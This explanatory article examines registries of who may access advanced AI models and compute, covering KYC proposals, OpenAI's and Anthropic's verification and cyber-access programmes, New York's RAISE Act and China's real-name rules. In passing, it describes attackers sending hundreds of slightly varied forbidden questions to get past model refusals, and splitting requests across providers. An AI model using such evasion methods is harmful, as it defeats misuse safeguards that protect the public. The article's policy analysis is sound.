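# Registries of who can access advanced AI: what they add to enforcement, and what they cost in privacy and power

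## What is a registry of access to advanced AI?

A registry of access to advanced AI is a record of which people or organisations may build, run or use frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A company or a government keeps the record, typically to help find out who was behind an account or a model that caused harm. Supporters want such registries because finding a misused account doesn't always reveal who used it. Critics object that a registry also exposes the many people on it who did nothing wrong, and that whoever controls it may end up controlling who gets to use the technology.

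Registration is common outside AI. Companies register with the state, as do securities dealers and laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens. Under what are called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, banks must verify a customer's identity before serving them and keep a record of it. The main proposals to apply such rules to AI date from 2023 and 2024, and by late 2026 one US state, New York, had begun to register the largest developers.

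### How people reach a model, and who can record them

Most people use advanced AI by signing in to an account on an app or a website, while the model runs on computers its developer controls. The developer therefore usually has at least an email address or phone number for each user, often has a payment card, and can demand more. Identity verification means checking that a person is who they claim to be, usually with an official document and a live photograph.

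Programmers usually use an application programming interface (API), a channel through which their own software sends requests to the model. Each request carries a secret key that the model's developer issued to a particular customer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's rules for this channel, which include know-your-customer (KYC) screening for "users with high output needs" and limits on how often a customer may send requests. But the key identifies only the direct customer. A tutoring company may serve a million pupils through one key, and the model's developer may never learn any of their names.

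Someone who wants to train a model, or to run one privately, can rent chips from a compute provider. The provider knows who pays the bill and how much computing power the customer uses, but not necessarily what the customer uses it for.

Open-weight models leave the fewest records of who uses them. Their developers publish the trained parameters (the "weights"), and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model without an account. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing these files, asks its users to accept its terms of service. *The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal for licensing AI users, estimates that this takes about a minute for someone who doesn't read the terms. After the download, nobody is in a position to keep a list of the model's users. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that the operator of a closed model can cut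 off access when a danger turns up, whereas nobody can do this for an open model from a single point. Someone who runs an open model on rented chips still appears in the chip provider's records, unlike someone who owns the chips.

### Four kinds of registry

Registries of access differ most in whom they list.

| Who is on the list | Who keeps it | What a typical entry contains | Who may consult it |
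|---|---|---|---|
| Developers or operators with a licence or registration | A government office | Legal name, addresses, owners, a contact person, sometimes details of the model | Officials; the public at most in part |
| Customers of compute providers | The provider | Proof of identity, intended project, amount of computing power | The provider, its auditors and a regulator |
| Verified users of capable models | The AI company, or a body that issues licences | Name, result of the identity check, stated purpose, level of access | Company staff; police and courts on a legal demand |
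| Organisations on a government-approved list | The government, together with the AI companies that apply the list | Name of the organisation and the models open to it | Officials and those AI companies |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, for example, creates a registry of AI developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, companies must register if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and earned, together with their affiliates, over $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services keeps the list. Under New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a privately held developer must give its addresses, a contact person and the name of everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. For a listed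 company, the threshold is 50%. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) explains that developers must renew their statements at least every two years and whenever ownership changes.

Few companies will meet those thresholds, and the likely ones are already well known. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* mentions OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials learn from the entry who owns a developer and whom to call, but the entry doesn't list the developer's customers.

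They would be in a compute provider's records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is a 2025 paper on how governments could control, and if necessary pause, the training of powerful models. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft would apply KYC checks to every customer above a set amount of computing power. The customer would prove its identity, document the AI project it has in mind and confirm that it complies with safety rules. (Some checks of this kind already exist.)

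User registries could be far longer, because a popular model can have millions of users. AI companies already offer vetted access, which gives users extra capabilities only after the company has checked their identity and purpose. A 2023 essay in TIME went further, proposing a system modelled on the qualifications of US service members. Each person using AI for hazardous work, such as designing biological agents, would have a unique number like the one on a driver's licence, so that professional bodies, courts and police could trace misuse.

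Government orders can also add fields to a user's record. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced the developer Anthropic to cut off two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. A company must know each user's nationality to obey such an order without cutting off everyone.

Approved lists cover organisations. The US government has a "trusted partner" list of companies that may use certain models before the public can. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty over how the list works. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the administration had still not published the framework. The last row of the table is therefore partly inferred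 from what such a list needs to function.

### Who someone is, and what they did

Any of these registries can hold both identity records and activity logs. An identity record describes an account's owner and may include a name, an address, the result of a document check and a stated purpose. It is short and rarely changes. An activity log shows how the account was used, including the prompts sent, the outputs received and the times. It grows with every use, and for someone who talks to a chatbot daily, it becomes close to a diary.

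An investigator usually needs both the log and the identity record, joined by an account number. The log might show that account 4471 asked for help with malware, but the investigator would need the identity record to find out who holds that account. The identity record alone would show only that a person has an account, which isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

Some proposals record identity and usage together from the start. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cloud providers would log all access and usage patterns under each customer's unique identity. *How to Count AIs* (2026) instead keeps people's identities separate from everyday transactions. It concerns AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, for instance by buying goods. Each agent would belong to a registered entity, which the paper calls an A-corp, and would show that entity's credential when it does business.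 The seller would not ordinarily learn which human is behind the agent, but investigators could find out later if they needed to.

That scheme registers systems, as several older AI registries do. New York City began listing its agencies' algorithmic tools after a 2019 mayoral order. China announced a registry in 2021 for algorithms that can sway public opinion, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to register contact details. McKernon and colleagues describe all three, and the entries they list cover the system and whoever is responsible for it, but not individual users. Hardware can also be registered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats a register of individual AI chips as one way for countries to report who owns computing power. An inspector checking whether a developer tested its model needs a registry of models, but would need a registry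 of people to learn who used that model on a given day.

### From registering models to licensing users

The early proposals were for registries of models. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. (Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018.) They wanted every developer of a model near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then the most striking system available, to report the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. These reports would go in confidence to a secure office, for example in the US Department of Commerce, and the developer would keep the model itself. It would be illegal for the developer or its customers to use an unregistered model of that size.

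Hadfield and colleagues wanted a registry partly to inform officials and partly to help enforcement. Officials who know who is building what can apply export controls and the existing bans on biological weapons. The proposal conceded that nearly everyone who registers will mean no harm, but argued that anyone who avoids such a light duty draws attention to themselves. That works only if somebody notices they are missing. A registry lists only the people who came forward, so the authorities need another source, such as a customer's complaint or a provider's records, to find those who didn't. The ban on using unregistered models partly meets this need, since a business can ask its supplier for proof of registration.

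The 2024 paper by McKernon and colleagues turned the idea into a detailed design. Hadfield co-wrote it, and the other two worked with the team. A model would qualify if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, with lower limits for models that specialise in dangerous fields such as biological weapons, or if it exceeded certain thresholds for size or training data. The developer would register the model before releasing it to the public and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Only approved officials could read most of the entry. Everyone else could only use a search page to check whether a given model was registered. Developers who failed to comply would pay a share of their annual turnover, but the design relies more on business customers, who would also be fined for using unregistered models.

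One optional field in this design lists a model's major clients, which would turn a registry of models into a partial registry of access. The paper also warns that the identities of people with access to a model and its training data are hazardous information, because thieves or saboteurs could target those people.

A registry differs from a licence in that a developer does not have to pass a test to register. McKernon and colleagues make a sharper distinction between the two. A licence decides in advance who may do something, and they thought safety testing was too immature to support that kind of judgement. But where using an unregistered model is illegal, an office that can remove a model from the registry can also take it off the market. Hadfield and colleagues had already listed removal as a penalty for deceptive reporting.

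ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI development, proposes three licences in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and would have to submit plans for reducing risk and for shutting the system down. A data centre or cloud company would need one if its capacity exceeded 10¹⁷ operations per second, and would have to track its hardware and apply know-your-customer rules. A data centre running continuously at 10¹⁷ operations per second would take a little over three years to reach 10²⁵, so this licence would cover many sites too small to train a frontier model alone. A business would need the third licence to build applications on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the application adds no significant capability. The licences are meant to control AI development, and the regulator could withdraw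 them, delete a developer's systems and prosecute. It would need records of who holds each licence to be able to withdraw it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also called for a licensing agency. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) rejected the idea as impractical and anti-competitive, and argued for standards enforced by a dedicated regulator.

*The AI Driver's Licence* extends licensing to users. Anyone who wanted to use an advanced system would study safety and ethics online for about five to twelve hours, pass a test and show valid identification. An international body would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit both the issuers and the AI companies, which would have to turn away unlicensed customers. The proposal leaves out background checks on the grounds that they would cost too much and slow the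 scheme down. The paper mentions the registry only in one line of a table of advantages, which notes that the licence could create a list of people with access to advanced AI, "helpful for investigations following non-compliance".

Their definition of an advanced system is a weak point. They borrow the EU's high-risk category, which depends on a system's purpose and includes uses in education and migration. A licence on that basis would list school administrators who use admissions software, but could miss someone asking a general chatbot about pathogens. They say the scope needs another look, and they expect that a costly or cumbersome licence would push users to a black market or to services abroad, where the registry would no longer record their access.

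### The life of an entry

Suppose a small biotechnology company in a country with know-your-customer (KYC) rules for computing power wants to rent several thousand chips to train a model on protein data. It applies to a cloud provider with its incorporation papers, its founder's passport and a description of the project. The provider verifies the documents and checks the names against international watchlists, as in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. If it finds no problems, it approves the account for a certain amount of computing power. Without approval, the company could still rent a few chips, but not enough to exceed the legal threshold.

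The activity log starts recording once training begins. The identity record stays as it was on the first day, so it goes out of date if the founder sells the company. New York therefore requires a new statement when ownership changes.

Eight months later, police trace an attack on a hospital to a server at the cloud provider. With a legal order, they give the provider the server's address and a time and ask which account was using it. The identity record for that account contains the names of the company and its founder. This is more than police would learn from an anonymous account with a stolen payment card, but they still don't know which employee was at the keyboard, or whether an outsider had stolen a password.

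The provider suspends the account while the police investigate, and keeps the entry as evidence. If the company was a victim of theft, the provider restores its access. If the founder was responsible, the provider closes the account permanently and may record the refusal as a separate entry, so that the founder cannot apply again under another company's name.

The remaining question is when to delete entries. Investigators would like to keep old ones because crimes can surface years later, but a customer who left long ago gains nothing from having a passport scan on file. Neither Hadfield and colleagues nor ControlAI sets a date for erasing an entry. *The AI Driver's Licence* doesn't either, and it makes the licence itself permanent unless new models require new training.

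## Who already keeps such registries?

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep records of who may use their models for sensitive work, chiefly in cybersecurity. They wrote the access rules themselves and changed them several times in 2026. Governments have done less. New York is about to register a few very large developers, China makes online services identify their users, and a US plan to identify foreign cloud customers has stalled.

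### OpenAI's verified organisations

OpenAI began to verify organisations in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), verified organisations gained access to advanced models on OpenAI's developer platform. Someone at the organisation had to show a government-issued ID from a supported country, and could use that ID for only one organisation in any 90 days. A person whose organisation OpenAI had banned would therefore need a second ID, or help from someone else, to return immediately under another name.

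In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), the analyst Avivah Litan pointed out that OpenAI was verifying organisations rather than their individual users. If an employee misused the account, OpenAI's record would lead to the colleague who had used a passport to verify the organisation.

OpenAI has since expanded its checks. *API Organization Verification* now describes separate checks for businesses and people, and a customer may need to pass both. A business gives its legal name, address and intended use, along with a tax or registration number if OpenAI asks for one. OpenAI may compare these details with official records and screen the applicant for risk. The person shows an original, physical ID and, if asked, takes a selfie. Each person can now verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI mentions no 90-day window.

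An organisation that fails OpenAI's check keeps whatever access it already had. It may be able to try again or appeal, but OpenAI won't explain a particular decision or manually override it. OpenAI's guidance gives no date for deleting the documents.

### Trusted access for security work

In February 2026 OpenAI added a narrower scheme for people who work in computer security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code. The code's owner, who wants to fix them, and an intruder, who wants to exploit them, can make this request in the same words. Refusing it would deny the owner help, but complying might help an intruder. OpenAI therefore relaxed some refusals for users who had established who they were and why they needed the help.

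The scheme began with an automated identity check. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that OpenAI then added tiers for customers willing to do more to prove they were genuine defenders. The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches. It reduces refusals on some models, and any adult in a supported region can apply. Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply. It reduces refusals on more models and also gives access to models made for cyber work, although one of these, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval. Paying more doesn't guarantee admission to either tier.

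OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how an organisation gets access. The organisation first fills in a form about itself and its security work. Persona, a company that checks identities for other businesses, then emails the contact person and verifies the business. After that, OpenAI assesses eligibility itself. An approved organisation still has no extra access until its own administrator switches it on for particular staff or projects. The administrator's settings amount to a second registry, and an investigator might need both registries.

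OpenAI's contract also requires an organisation to keep its entry accurate by reporting any material change to what it wrote on the form. Failing to report one is a breach. The contract ties access to credentials that OpenAI has approved: the organisation's account number, its secret keys and its individual user accounts. These credentials link the identity record to the activity log. The organisation may not share them with outsiders and is liable for everything done with them. But several employees or programs may use the same key, so the log may identify only a project and not the person who made a request.

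OpenAI can suspend or end an organisation's access at its sole discretion, without a refund. It acknowledges that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and asked the account holders to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

A separate rule deals with stolen accounts. A fraudster can trick somebody into revealing a password, but a hardware security key is a small physical device holding a secret that never leaves it, so a thief would need the device to sign in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that individual members would need such a key from 1 September 2026, but under OpenAI's guidance, existing members have until 1 October. Individual members must also turn on a stricter security setting, which OpenAI's *Introducing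 Advanced Account Security* (2026) had presented in April as optional. Members who don't comply return to standard access but keep their accounts and chats, and they must verify their identity again to regain the access they lost.

The key helps investigators because a registered user can less easily blame a stranger with a stolen password. But the user could still have lent somebody the key, or malware could have taken over the computer after the user signed in. The rule doesn't cover organisations, which go through a separate procedure.

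Joining Daybreak doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps prompts and outputs. Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the AI company doesn't store what they send or receive. To use GPT-6 Cyber, these customers generally also need Private Safety Processing, which CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes as a way to monitor for misuse without keeping the customer's prompts. OpenAI could thus hold a detailed identity record for such a customer but hardly any log of their activity.

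### Anthropic's identity checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. It also uses Persona, so the same contractor handles records for both companies. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried about what would happen to their data.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for an original photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Anyone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Users may be asked for verification when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. These categories are so broad that users can't easily tell whether they will be asked. In The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*,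 an Anthropic employee called the checks "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", the release of the company's most capable models.

Anthropic added these records to its consumer privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the new section, which covers the document image, ID number and date of birth. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the changes don't apply to business plans or the developer platform, which have their own terms.

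Persona holds the ID and the selfie. Anthropic says it doesn't copy or store them, but its staff can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. It promises not to share the data with anyone else except in response to valid legal process.

Anthropic's policy sets no specific period for keeping ID documents, selfies or the templates made from people's faces, according to CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users*. Anthropic keeps personal data for as long as is "reasonably necessary", and Persona says that the period depends on the organisation that requested the check. What appears to be an earlier wording of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* said that Persona had to delete the data within limits set by Anthropic. There may well be a deadline, then, but users can't hold either company to it without knowing what it is. Security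 incidents at verification firms have made the question of deletion more pressing.

An account can still be banned after its user passes the identity check. The earlier wording listed several reasons, including repeated violations of the usage policy, being under 18 and creating the account from an unsupported location. Banned users can appeal.

### Anthropic's three tiers for security work

Anthropic's counterpart to Daybreak is the Cyber Verification Program. It offered a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when Anthropic introduced three tiers. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, all three relax only the cyber safeguards, so an approved security researcher gets no extra help with biology.

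The lowest tier, Defense Access, is for work such as responding to incidents and analysing malware. Individuals can apply with an ID and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. Organisations must also confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their secret keys at least every seven days.

Red Team Access is for people who, with permission, attack systems to find weaknesses. Only organisations can join, with up to 75 approved users each. Applicants must confirm that they run background checks and use company-controlled devices, among other measures, and must support their application with evidence. A testing firm might cite an industry accreditation or public credit for a vulnerability it found. A smaller firm without these can submit several documents together, including a recent client reference or test report and proof that it registered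 as a business at least a year ago. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

This is much stricter than an identity check. A criminal with a genuine passport would pass one but would struggle to produce an accreditation or a client reference. The same requirements make it harder for an honest new firm to get in.

The top tier, Specialized Access, covers tests of systems such as power grids and the networks that transfer money between banks. Each organisation may have up to 25 approved users, and must show that it has authority to test these systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target for review time. The government therefore helps decide who joins a company's list, separately from its own trusted-partner list. Anthropic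 doesn't specify which agency is involved or whether officials keep the applications.

At the two upper tiers, an organisation may give access only to members of the team it named in its application. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it removes somebody. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days and use the generally available models in the meantime.

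Members normally have to let Anthropic retain data on their use so it can look for misuse. Exempt organisations can use the programme internally under zero data retention. Anthropic also plans to let some organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control.

The exemption follows a dispute over activity logs. From 9 June 2026, under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that had previously had zero data retention. It argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through. Staff could read a conversation only through a controlled process, such as after an automated system had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time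 they did so. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

The rule lasted less than three months. CX Today reported that Anthropic dropped it for Mythos and Fable 5.1 after business customers objected. Large customers could therefore bargain over their activity logs. Consumers had no such choice, because Anthropic already retained their conversations. It keeps those conversations for five years if consumers let it use them to improve its models.

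### Google, Microsoft and customers' customers

IT Brew reported that in 2025 Microsoft instead let customers set access permissions for the OpenAI models it hosts, and that Google offered similar controls for its Gemini app. An employer can use these permissions to decide which of its staff may use a model. The permissions rely on the employer's staff records, and they wouldn't reveal that the employer was a front for a criminal group.

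Both companies, like Amazon, also sell access to Claude through their clouds. Their customers can join Anthropic's programme, but they must first link their cloud account to an Anthropic account. The link lets Anthropic trace activity on another company's computers to an approved organisation.

The security programmes also restrict resale, because a secret key identifies only the direct customer. OpenAI bans customer-facing uses of Daybreak and directs companies that want them to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service. For example, a security firm may use Claude to test a client's network and hand over a finished report, as long as the client never sends requests to the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

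### Renting the chips

None of these programmes covers a customer who trains a new model on rented chips. To cover such customers, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that the US government make cloud companies follow know-your-customer rules like those for banks. One of their reasons was that a foreign company barred by American export controls from buying advanced chips could often rent the same chips over the internet.

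The scheme has four main steps:

1. The government and the industry set a threshold of computing power, high enough to spare ordinary customers and adjustable as technology changes. A provider can estimate a customer's total from the number of chips, their speed and the rental time, without looking at the customer's code. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.
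2. The provider establishes the identity of any customer above the threshold. As in banking, this means finding out who really controls the company, since the name on the contract may belong to a shell.
3. The provider keeps records, so that officials can later find out who used a large amount of computing power.
4. The provider reports high-risk customers to the government. The records of other customers stay with the provider.

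Egan and Heim argued that this control would be more precise than a ban on selling chips, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and can suspend access at any time. A chip that has left the country is much harder to recall. But a customer could stay below the scheme's threshold at each of several providers, none of which would see the total. Egan and Heim also considered international cooperation necessary, because customers could otherwise move to a provider abroad.

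The US government was already working on a related rule. In January 2021, President Trump signed an order telling the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers to hide their location. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who train powerful models. Commerce proposed a rule covering both requirements in January 2024.

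Under the proposal, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and of whoever ultimately owned each account. They would have had to record names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, payment details and the IP addresses customers connected from, and keep these records for two years after an account was closed or last used. They would also have had to tell the government about foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could have restricted or banned accounts linked to particular people or countries.

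This was broader than Egan and Heim's scheme in one respect, because the identity check had no computing threshold. It would have listed a foreign student renting one small server but not an American company training a frontier model. To tell foreign customers from American ones, a provider would also have had to ask Americans for some evidence of who they were.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. His 2021 order still called for identity checks, but the Commerce Department had issued no final rule by the end of 2025. Cloud companies may check customers for commercial reasons or to comply with sanctions and export controls, but the proposed rule is not binding.

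### Developers in New York, users in China

New York's registry of developers under the RAISE Act will not hold users' passport scans or prompts, so it will expose far less than the companies' own records do. An investigator trying to find out who used an account would still have to ask the developer for its customer records.

China requires many online services to identify their individual users. Under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, companies that offer messaging or let people publish information online must obtain users' real identities and refuse service to anyone who withholds them. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, applied a similar duty to many AI services. A draft of the 2023 measures on generative AI repeated the duty. The final version left it out, but the earlier rules remained in force.

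For most people the check takes only a moment. Users typically enter a mobile number and a code sent by text message. Chinese telephone companies must already verify the identity of anyone who gets a number, so the AI company can rely on that verification. Police can match the name held by the telephone company to the number and conversations held by the AI company.

Since July 2025, people in China have also been able to use a national online identity service. The state verifies them once and gives them a credential for registering with websites and apps without showing their name or ID number, but the state can find out which services they have joined. Use of the credential is officially voluntary.

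Network operators in China must keep certain logs for at least six months. Generative AI providers there must take action, such as restricting or closing accounts, against people who use their services to break the law, and must report them to the authorities. A person in China who won't give an identity can lose the service altogether, whereas a user who loses the extra access in the American companies' programmes can usually go on using the ordinary product. But the Chinese rules don't reach anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, and several leading Chinese developers publish such models.

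| Scheme | Who is listed | What is recorded | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's organisation verification | Organisations and the people who verify them | Business details, ID, sometimes a selfie | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Individuals and organisations doing security work | Identity or business check, stated purpose, approved credentials | OpenAI; Persona for its business checks |
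| Anthropic's identity checks | Users who receive a request | ID, sometimes a selfie | Persona, which holds the images; Anthropic when needed; authorities with valid legal process |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Individuals and organisations doing security work | Identity or business check, evidence of security work; usually also prompts and outputs | Anthropic and Persona; the US government takes part in reviewing the top tier |
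| Egan and Heim's scheme (proposal) | Customers above a threshold of computing power | Identity, owners, computing power used | The provider; the government for high-risk customers |
| US cloud-customer rule (proposal) | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Identity, owners, payment details, internet addresses | The provider; the government for reported AI training |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The largest frontier developers | Addresses, owners, contact person | The state's financial regulator; the public at most in part |
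| China's real-name rules | Users of online services, including many AI services | Usually a telephone number linked to a verified identity; network logs | The AI company and the telephone company, each in part; the authorities |

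## How would a registry help to investigate a breach of the rules?

A registry mainly helps investigators identify who is behind an account they have already found. It is much less useful for finding the account, which usually requires an activity log, a victim's complaint or ordinary police work. Supporters claim several other benefits, but each depends on something outside the registry, such as developers registering honestly or companies comparing their records.

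### Finding those whom the rules bind

A regulator can't inspect a developer it doesn't know about. Registration tells it which developers and models the rules cover, and whom to call in an emergency. McKernon and colleagues compare this with the registration of ordinary companies, which must name an agent to receive legal papers so that a court case can begin. Officials could also match incident reports to a registered model and its developer.

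A registry helps investigators only if developers register and fill in the form truthfully. McKernon and colleagues concede that developers have reasons not to, including the time registration takes and the prospect of further regulation.

A regulator can use other records to find a developer who avoids registering. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity and money, so chip sellers, power companies and cloud providers may have some record of it. The regulator could list everyone who bought more than a set amount, cross off the registered developers and question the rest.

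Cloud bills are probably the easiest of these records to use, because they already show how much computing power each customer has rented. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the legal threshold, so that the provider has time to check a customer before it exceeds the threshold. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers need either far less computing power than a frontier developer or clearly more than the threshold.

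A large bill doesn't prove an offence, though. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing power as training it. A customer whose bill covers 2 × 10²⁶ operations might therefore have trained a model with only 5 × 10²⁵, half of New York's threshold. The provider may also be unable to tell whether the customer is training a new model or running a finished one.

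The comparison also misses anyone whose chips appear in no record. In 2023 Egan and Heim cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run. Only a minority held AI chips, and nobody knew exactly how many.

A registry of AI agents would need a similar cross-check. *How to Count AIs* argues that the law must require agents to register and businesses to check the agents' credentials. If businesses didn't check, an unregistered agent could go on trading.

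### Linking an act to a person

When an AI agent does harm, investigators must link the act to the agent, and then the agent to a person or company that a court can hold responsible. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, which describes the national identity system for AI agents that they helped build in China. A log can provide the first link, and a registry can provide the second by identifying the agent's owner. They point out that without the owner's name, even a perfectly detailed record of what the agent did leaves investigators without a defendant.

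The name in a registry may belong to the wrong person. He and colleagues warn about people who lend their identity to somebody else, so the record leads to a real person who isn't responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that a link to a legal identity can help even when its owner isn't fully responsible for what the agent did. That seems right for an investigation, since somebody who lent out a passport probably knows who asked for it. But investigators should treat a registry entry as a lead rather than proof of responsibility.

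According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), such systems for AI agents are still at an early stage, and it is too soon to tell whether they will be effective or practical at scale. They will have to withstand tampering and attempts to get around them.

Identity records could also link accounts at different companies. Someone planning an attack might ask one company's model for half of the help and another's for the rest, so that neither company sees the whole plan. If both companies had checked the same passport, they could recognise that they had the same customer. Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that customers can evade screening by splitting orders into fragments, and recommends looking at a customer's orders together.

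The companies would first have to compare their lists, and Egan and Heim caution that American competition law may restrict what rivals can share. One technique they suggest is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both lists without revealing the others. Many honest people use two chatbots, so a match is useful only when at least one of the companies already has a reason to suspect the account. The comparison also fails if the offender uses a different front person at each company.

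A registry entry can also serve as evidence. If a customer told the AI company that it would test only its own network, and the activity log shows it attacking someone else's, the customer can hardly claim that it had disclosed this work. Egan and Heim want compute providers to record refusals as well as approvals, so that investigators can see who tried to get access and failed.

The strength of such evidence depends on how much detail the company recorded. He and colleagues describe systems that identify an agent once per session, with every request, or with every message. A session record alone might show that an agent connected, but not that it sent a particular request.

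### Keeping offenders out and letting others stay

Someone who loses an account can get a new email address within minutes, but not a new passport. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* lists repeat violators and fraudulent accounts among the problems that identity checks help to curb. A reseller can get around a limit on reusing an ID by paying strangers to verify accounts, although each account then costs more and adds a potential witness. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, therefore surely overstates the effect when it says that OpenAI's original limit completely blocked the black-market trade in bulk accounts.

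To recognise a banned user, a company must keep something from the original check, such as the document number or a template of the face. If it deletes everything, the same passport will work again. Unless companies share their lists, a banned user can also go to a competitor.

Better records could also spare other users from losing access. If a company discovers a danger but doesn't know who its users are, it may have to cut off everyone or no one. In *The Access Layer Is Now a National Security Asset*, Rodger Desai (2026) cited the worldwide shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026 as evidence that many AI companies can't reliably tell who is using their models. Desai has a commercial interest in this claim because he runs Prove, which sells identity checks.

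A company would also need a way to separate a dangerous ability from the rest of the model if it wanted to remove that ability for only some users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) presents a training method called GRAM that does this. In one experiment, GRAM isolated knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. The largest models tested had 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A company could then offer the virology part only to approved laboratories, if it kept an up-to-date registry of them. It could also use the registry to warn those laboratories about a fault without alarming everyone else.

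Finally, people may behave better if they know their names are on file. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* expects verified identities and auditable records to deter misuse. Deterrence is difficult to measure because nobody can count the crimes that people decided not to commit. It also works only if would-be offenders believe somebody will look at the records and have no easy alternative, such as an open-weight model.

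Compute providers may also need to be deterred from skipping their checks. Egan and Heim ask how a regulator would notice, given that a provider knows far more about its own systems than the regulator does. They recommend substantial penalties and suggest paying rewards to employees who report violations.

### A case from complaint to suspect

Suppose an AI agent texts a bank's customers, posing as the bank's fraud department, and persuades some of them to move their savings to a "safe" account. One customer loses £30,000 and goes to the police. They can read the messages on her phone, but can't tell which company's model wrote them or which user account the agent ran under.

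*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the account. With the customer's permission, the police reply to the agent from her phone and include a made-up reference number, KV-58T2QX. The agent passes the message to its model to get a reply, so the number is recorded in the AI company's activity log. The police then give the number and the time to several AI companies, and each searches a few minutes of its own logs. One company finds the number in a session belonging to account 7310. The police don't see the conversations of the AI companies' other customers.

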